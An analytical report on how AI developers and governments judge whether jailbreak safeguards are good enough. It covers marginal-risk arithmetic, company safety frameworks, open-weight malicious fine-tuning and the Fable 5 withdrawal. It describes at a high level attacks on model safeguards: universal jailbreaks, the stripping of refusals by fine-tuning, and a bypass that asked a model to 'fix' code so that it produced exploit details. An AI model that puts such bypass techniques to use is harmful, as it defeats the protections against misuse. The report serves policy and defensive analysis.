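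Some laws also set a severity threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In the worked example, if an attack would kill 100,000 people instead of 10,000, the 18 people who find their own jailbreak would add 18 expected deaths a year, and the model would fail the limit of 5 even without a leak.

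### Absolute or marginal risk

The specialists in that survey estimated the effect of language models in general, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model has to choose what to compare it with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI models, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model.

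The choice can reverse the decision. In the worked example, the 56 people who get through in a year with a leak add 5.6 expected deaths compared with a world without the model, which is over the limit of 5. If an open model with no safeguards already gives them four-fifths of the same help, the new model adds only 1.1. If the open model gives them all of it, the new model adds none, and its developer could switch off every safeguard and still meet the limit.

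Clymer and colleagues don't settle on one baseline. They describe it in one place as a world without this assistant and in another as a world without any assistant.

The case for counting other models is that a safeguard does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, while it still costs money and blocks harmless users. By October 2025, at least six companies had referred to competitors' models in this way in their safety policies, though some of those policies have since changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a developer that used the newest open model as its baseline could justify dropping its safeguards for a given ability within about a year.

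*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open releases. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass closed ones and lighter checks for those well behind. But it notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available, so claims of low marginal risk often have little evidence to support them.

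Williams and colleagues argue that weakening safeguards to match a competitor leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The developer also has to be right that the competitor's model is as capable and less protected, which is hard to establish from outside. Public tests such as FAR.AI's leaderboard have since made it easier to compare safeguards, but they don't show whether the less protected model could give the same dangerous help.

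Total risk can keep growing even when developers estimate each model's marginal risk accurately. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases could multiply that risk by about 2.6, though each increase looks minor. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also warns of this and finds that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use. Competition could make the problem worse, since the least careful company would in effect set the standard for the others.

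Some critics reject the approach outright. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second, equally careless laboratory wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where no regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

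Arithmetic supports the critics on one point. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and if one developer stopped, it would still be 96%. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds only about 3 percentage points, but that figure is small because the other two already make a disaster so likely.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a single developer's decision changes. But if every developer uses it, nobody is checking the total risk. A developer could report its risk against both baselines, a world without modern AI and the world as it is, so that readers can see the difference.

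### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Nearly every number in such a calculation is uncertain, as the modelers acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Anterola and colleagues chose all the inputs to their cyber model themselves, for illustration. The nine cyberattack models come with advice not to use their exact numbers for decisions yet.

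*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why risk methods from nuclear power and aerospace don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers in those industries can list most of the ways a system might fail and put bounds on them. Nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose model, because it works in open-ended settings. The paper also found no consensus on good practice in AI risk modelling.

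A precise-looking result can also mislead. A developer that wants to release a model can choose inputs that bring the risk below the limit, for example by assuming that the average attacker gives up after 10 hours instead of 20, and a reader may not notice. Choosing the most cautious value for every input avoids this problem, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious estimates amount to "crying wolf" and burden developers for no reason.

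But a developer makes these guesses whether or not it writes them down. Suppose it releases a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak, about the time UK AISI's experts needed for the more robust of two models they compared. With the other inputs from the worked example, 497 people a year would jailbreak it, adding about 50 expected deaths, ten times the limit. If the developer thinks seven hours is enough, it must believe something different, such as that there are only about 100 would-be attackers, or that each is a tenth as likely to succeed. Those beliefs may well be correct, but outsiders can dispute them only if the developer states them. Anterola and colleagues use the same reasoning to translate companies' existing thresholds for dangerous abilities into the annual harm they imply.

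Researchers can also improve the guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) borrows the nuclear industry's practice of asking experts for estimates where data is lacking. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval, following a procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. To avoid tiring the experts, researchers can skip questions about inputs that AI would barely change.

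The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together. Agreement doesn't make those estimates right, and a trial of laboratory skill can't measure how many people want to start an epidemic. But the comparison suggests that developers shouldn't rely on subject experts alone for these inputs.

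A developer can also check which conclusions depend on the inputs. In the worked example, the number of attackers doesn't affect whether patch time or effort matters more, because the people who find their own jailbreak and those who use a leaked one both increase in proportion to it. But the answer changes with how long attackers persist. If the average attacker gives up after 20 hours instead of 10, 135 people a year find their own jailbreak and the two-week leak adds only about 33. The developer would then do better to make jailbreaks harder than to patch them faster, so it needs a reasonable estimate of persistence before it decides where to spend its money.

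## How AI developers set and apply their own bar

At least twelve AI companies have published policies on when they will require stronger safeguards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Most follow roughly the same steps. The developer tests what a model can do. If the model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, staff have to show that its safeguards are good enough, and someone senior decides whether they are. Most developers state their limit in words rather than as a calculable amount of expected harm, so the decision depends heavily on who interprets the wording.

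### Anthropic

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on May 14, 2025, the company could release a model that had crossed a capability threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. For weapons, the threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. Later that month, it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule that out.

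The standard allowed some jailbreaks because it used the word "consistently". A jailbreak that produced one answer and then stopped working would not have caused a model to fail. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft of the model.

Until version 3, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version, 3.4 (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

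| Threshold | Robustness recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training | Safeguards "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" | Classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, with red-teaming and bounties |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons for well-funded teams | Even well-funded, well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | Protections at least as strong as those above, covering more kinds of request |
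| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | The same, including attackers backed by leading states | In-house red-teaming that finds more jailbreaks than bounty participants do |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting the first recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt. The minimum it sets for its own classifiers is easier to check, because testers can run the same attacks on the old and new systems. That minimum is also fairly low, since one participant beat the first Constitutional Classifiers with a universal jailbreak within a week of their public trial.

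The red-teaming target in the last row is more demanding, and Anthropic has already reported reaching it for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that the company compared with its own bounties from April to September 2026. Anthropic had decided in advance that its internal findings had to match or exceed those of all bounty participants combined. It completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early. A strong red team makes Anthropic's future tests more informative, but it only measures safeguards, so the company could reach this target and still have weak classifiers.

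Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releasing the models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major part in the argument for going ahead.

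Employees lower in the company provide some checks. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic determined that it had met that threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both can be true. But the rule on outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could announce that it had met the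 threshold without triggering a compulsory review.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model must meet the same requirement during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

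OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Staff now present their evidence in a Safeguards Report, which can include red-team results, bounties, benchmarks and the number of jailbreaks seen in earlier releases. No single result is decisive. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the report and can recommend release, stronger protections or a delay. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

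OpenAI went through this process quickly with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model and had scaled up testing of its safeguards. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 28, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, after pausing the run until new security requirements were in place. It declared Astra its first Critical model on September 1 and released it two days later.

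The whole process took 27 days from the first announcement. OpenAI was testing and strengthening the safeguards during that time, so its assessment wasn't limited to the final two days. But outsiders had only those two days to question the decision after learning which threshold applied.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on August 18 that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed. The breach at Hugging Face, an AI company, had exposed a gap in a system built around model releases. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), which suggests that the models involved didn't have those safeguards.

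In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. It was still working on a framework to make the practice official. By November it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Astra had therefore come out under rules that OpenAI already considered inadequate for its next models.

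### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version of its policy, the company could release a model that had reached one of these levels only after an internal governance body had accepted a safety case. In April 2026 it published version 3.1 of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement, partly because it strengthens security against insiders and well-resourced groups who might try to steal a model. But the analysis finds the new section on governance thin, and criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

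Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still releasing the weights of its main models. Under the framework, Meta identifies particular catastrophes, such as the spread of an engineered disease, and assesses whether a model would help someone cause one. If the model would significantly help, Meta classes the risk as high and withholds the model from general release until safeguards have reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe and no safeguard could prevent it, Meta stops development. The word "uniquely" makes the strictest threshold depend on marginal risk, because a model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophe that someone could already cause with another model.

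xAI, the developer of Grok, used a number. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set a limit on how often a model could answer restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons. A critical essay, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes it as an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". xAI didn't specify whether the requests would come with jailbreaks.

xAI's current rules on accepting risk contain no numerical limit such as one in 20. xAI (2026) commits to releasing a model only if its risks, with a safety margin, are "acceptable". It makes an overall judgement based on how likely and how large the harm could be, how good the safeguards are, and how reliable the tests were. This approach describes the problem better than a limit of one in 20, but it makes it much harder for outsiders to tell when xAI has broken the rule.

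### What each criterion would fail

Neither a numerical nor a verbal standard is inherently strict. The table compares some criteria that are in use or have been proposed, including FAR.AI's Minimal Standard and a claim with a fixed budget of expert hours.

| Criterion | A model fails if | A model can pass even if |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first industry recommendation | One jailbreak keeps working reliably | Many jailbreaks each work briefly |
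| OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" | Leaders judge that too much risk of severe harm remains | Experts find a universal jailbreak within hours |
| xAI's 2025 limit | It answers 5% or more of restricted requests on xAI's test | An attack outside the test works every time |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | A known or easily found combination of public techniques works reliably | An adaptive attacker breaks it cheaply |
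| More than 1,000 expert hours | A qualified team finds a universal jailbreak sooner | A larger team finds one after 1,500 hours |

The second row is close to what happened with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released after blocking the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. OpenAI could reasonably argue that monitoring and account bans reduced the remaining risk. But the framework doesn't specify what result would have forced a different decision.

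A numerical limit can force a decision only if the developer has also fixed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model answered almost no harmful chat requests when asked directly, and 1–2% when users tried a jailbreak. Both results are well under the old 5% limit, but the violation rate was 30% on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents. Whether Grok 4.20 would meet the limit therefore depends on whether "restricted queries" included tasks for agents.

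FAR.AI later found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58, which makes even the chat result less reassuring. Grok 4.5 was a newer model, but the gap is probably due more to differences in the attacks than to a sudden collapse in xAI's safeguards.

The 5% limit itself would also have been weak. If every attempt had a 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety. That is a fair criticism of the number xAI chose, but it isn't a good argument against using numbers. Because xAI published the limit, outsiders could calculate that it was too generous, which they couldn't have done with a standard such as "acceptable".

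One advantage of qualitative standards is that they can account for bad results that no rule covers. By contrast, when a launch depends on a single number, the developer has a strong reason to improve that number, for example by training the model on prompts like those in the test. The two kinds of standard work better together, with a published number as the minimum and a broader judgement that can still stop the release of a model that meets it. None of these five developers has published a minimum for the hours or dollars a jailbreak must take.

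### Selected access

A developer can set different bars for different users. Anthropic's policy has allowed this since October 2024. A model on general release had to withstand intensive red-teaming, but Anthropic could instead rely on access controls and monitoring for staff, safety testers and sufficiently trusted customers.

Anthropic applies that idea by offering Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to selected users. In October 2026, it expanded the programme that gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards (Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). OpenAI similarly limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

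In the earlier worked example, 18 of 1,000 would-be attackers found a jailbreak that took 40 hours. Suppose the developer instead offers the model without safeguards to approved users, and the same 1,000 people try to get in by applying under false names or stealing an approved user's password. To keep the number who succeed at 18, vetting and account security would have to stop 98.2% of them.

Keeping attackers out of a selected-access programme may be achievable, since checking a company's identity is a more familiar task than predicting every possible jailbreak. But an attacker who does get in can use the model's full ability, whereas some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Monitoring is also less useful, because the legitimate work on these accounts looks like an attack. Selected access is therefore safest when the developer admits only a few organisations it knows well, but that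 is also when it does the least for everyone else's security.

When a developer restricts access to prevent misuse, it also chooses who gets the best defensive tools. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder. xAI's current framework lets the company reserve a model's full functions for trusted partners and government agencies. Selective access isn't necessarily a mistake, but it gives approved users an advantage.

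### Open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so testing how hard the original model is to jailbreak reveals almost nothing about the risk. The developer has to find out what the model could do for an attacker who has removed every safeguard and tried to make the model more dangerous.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI put the larger one through what its researchers called malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. They compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

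Both versions of gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology but didn't advance the frontier much. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached the High threshold even after this training, and OpenAI released the weights.

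The test was demanding because OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match at the time. It was also optimistic, because OpenAI had to predict what people might do with the weights over many years, and training methods keep getting better and cheaper. The margin in biology may also have been narrow, since only weeks earlier OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in that field as a precaution.

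OpenAI judged gpt-oss against both an absolute limit, the High threshold, and a marginal comparison with other open models. If gpt-oss had crossed the threshold and other open models had proved just as capable, the marginal comparison would have supported release even though the absolute limit did not. A developer should decide which test takes priority before it sees the results.

### The case for letting developers decide

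Developers know their models best because they can test a model months before anyone outside sees it, read its internal activations and measure how many customers a stricter classifier would block. OpenAI's own searches of Astra, for example, found more than the outside companies did. An outside body without this information could easily set a bar too low for one model and too high for another.

Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, changing its definition of a dangerous biological ability in one revision and its threshold for AI research in two. A legislature would have needed far longer to make these changes. OpenAI paused training of Astra's successors without waiting for an order, and tightened its rules as it learned from its own incidents.

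In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues more broadly for developers taking the lead. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and the others copy it to attract staff and customers. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and at least eleven companies followed. OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators soon after Amodei did in September 2026.

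But a company can copy the form of another's policy and still have a weaker one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and OpenAI the highest for risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, even though it had a published framework. The grades come from one campaigning organisation and cover much more than jailbreaks, but they are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that some developers leave out defences that others already use.

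### The case against

The strongest reason for doubt is commercial interest. In each company, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for revenue, and the company can lose customers if it delays a launch. When a standard is as flexible as "sufficiently minimized", even someone acting in good faith will tend to judge the evidence sufficient if they want to launch.

Developers can answer that they have held models back to their own disadvantage. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This suggests that caution doesn't always displease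 investors, though they may have been reacting to other things. A welcome six-week delay is also weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to give up its lead. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had already declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

A second objection is that a developer can change the rules when they become inconvenient. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop these policies, explains that they were meant to put pressure on companies. If a company had said it couldn't safely train a model without certain protections, its staff would work urgently to build them. That pressure disappears if staff expect the company to rewrite the requirement when the deadline comes.

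Anthropic keeps some of the pressure on itself through public roadmap goals, such as the one on red-teaming, but it says these are not hard commitments. It also publishes each change to its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the recent ones, so readers can see when the bar changes, though they can't prevent it. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judges in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. GovAI values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

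When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind also warned, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

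Under the conditions OpenAI attached to its clause, it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. They would prevent OpenAI from quietly lowering its safeguards to match the weakest on the market, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the conditions.

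Under its current policy, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model over the AI research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy makes no firm commitment for cases where a close competitor cannot make that argument, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and the board and the trust would have to approve any decision that relied heavily on the competitor's conduct.

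Anthropic responds to this objection that no single company can fix the problem, and that if Anthropic alone stopped, the world might lose a developer that does safety research. It has committed to publishing a comparison with its competitors whenever it relies on this kind of argument about marginal risk.

Anthropic concludes in its own policy that third parties, rather than developers themselves, should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough.

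## When a jailbreak is found after release: the Fable 5 withdrawal and severity scores

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak, and the public couldn't use the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to measure the danger. Anthropic and others have since proposed scales for grading the severity of jailbreaks, similar to those security specialists use for software flaws.

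### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted partners in its defensive-security programme, Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private companies had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation of the model as showing that UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Both accounts can be true if this jailbreak didn't unlock enough kinds of request to count as universal.

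Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, then found another way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique amounted to asking the model to fix the code.

The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, soon afterwards. The officials decided to restrict the model, and President Trump approved. Late on the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models.

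Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody. In *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Stan (2026) described this as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they need controls to establish a user's nationality.

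According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave more detail on social media. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. The article also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If officials did believe this, it would help explain their haste.

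Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It complied with the order but objected that these grounds did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as they follow a fair and transparent process set out in law.

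The two sides then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

### Did the jailbreak give anyone a new ability?

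The government had reason to worry about the model itself. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account could use that ability.

Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing of the kind. In its own tests, Anthropic found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

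These tests are good evidence that the flaws in the Amazon report were of little use to attackers. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because what an attacker learns by asking a model to fix code depends on the code. Somebody who made the same request about software with a subtle flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find might have learned something new. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any ability unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't include a test on harder code.

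Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government, to read the Amazon report. She concluded that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. She argued that defenders won't keep up with attackers unless AI models can help them in this way. Techzine reports that she was the only outside expert to have read the report and that she thought no jailbreak had occurred. Moussouris is well qualified, but Anthropic chose her, and other specialists couldn't check her reading against the original.

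Government testers at CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards as they were in June and again after Anthropic strengthened them. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole and does not establish how much the Amazon technique could have revealed. The lifting of the controls also does not show that officials came to accept Anthropic's view, because by then the company had changed the safeguards and made several promises.

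### The fix and the promises

The main change was the new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, and somebody who adapted it might succeed more often.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. So a user who repeats the Amazon researchers' requests today may well get much the same answers from Opus 4.8. The classifier did very little about the flaws in the report, though it makes sense as protection against harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. It also led to more wrongly blocked requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

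Taking the model offline did have one benefit. By June 15 the press had published enough of the technique for any attacker to copy it, but Fable 5 was already unavailable, and the classifier was in place when the model returned. How much this protection mattered depends on whether the technique could have revealed anything dangerous.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers on hand during the tests. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes independently, and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It is setting aside computing power for government research and will take part in a clearinghouse for software flaws created by a June 2 executive order. A new team will monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. Most of these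 promises would help officials assess the next jailbreak sooner, but none establishes what kind of jailbreak would justify another suspension.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on the idea that some requests its classifiers block are harmless. It published a list of what the classifiers should do with four kinds of cybersecurity request.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
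|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better establish who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
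| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin consists of the requests in the last two rows that the classifiers block anyway. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 by how dangerous it looks, harmful requests score at least 0.7, and a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 0.2. If the classifier blocks everything scoring 0.6 or higher, a harmful request that would have scored 0.75 now scores 0.55 and gets through. If it blocks everything scoring 0.4 or higher, that request stays blocked. The jailbreak then works only on requests that would have scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which are all harmless. An attacker would have to lower the score by more than 0.3 to get a harmful request through.

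These numbers are invented, and a real classifier doesn't rank requests so neatly, but they show why Anthropic treats some bypasses as minor. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets into the margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak reported by then had been minor.

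A wide margin makes bypasses more common, though less dangerous. GPT-5.5 found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report without a bypass, because OpenAI's safeguards didn't block the request. If Anthropic had allowed such requests too, the researchers would have had no jailbreak to report. A government that punishes any bypass therefore gives developers a reason to block fewer borderline requests, which is the opposite of what it wants.

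But a developer could excuse almost any embarrassing bypass by later saying it fell within the margin. Anthropic published its detailed list after Fable 5 returned, so outsiders couldn't have compared the Amazon technique with it in June. The boundary is also hard to apply in advance. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other models could have found it and high-risk otherwise, but when a user asks Fable 5 to fix some code, the classifier can't determine which kind of flaw the code contains. And the boundary changes whenever another developer releases a better model.

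### Any bypass, a universal jailbreak or a new ability

The government never published the standard it applied. If the standard was that a model as capable as Fable 5 must have no bypasses, no developer could meet it, for the same reasons that rule out a "no jailbreaks" criterion before release. Anthropic argued this on the day of the order, warning that such a rule would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

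Sacks's account suggests a more moderate rule: a developer must fix a credible jailbreak when officials ask or else withdraw the model. CNAS likewise describes the directive as a response to Anthropic's failure to immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. A developer could comply with that rule, as Anthropic eventually did. But if the rule ignores severity, developers must treat every jailbreak as an emergency, and each hurried fix is likely to block additional harmless requests.

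Anthropic defended itself with two standards. Before launch and in its June 12 statement, it stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It also argued that the reported technique gave attackers no ability they couldn't get from other models. These standards can lead to opposite decisions, as the table shows.

| Finding | Any bypass | Universal jailbreak | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
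| Amazon's technique on Fable 5 | Fails | Passes | Passes, on Anthropic's tests |
| UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before OpenAI's fixes | Fails | Fails | Depends on what attackers could already do with other models |
| A one-off prompt that reveals an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software (hypothetical) | Fails | Passes | Fails |

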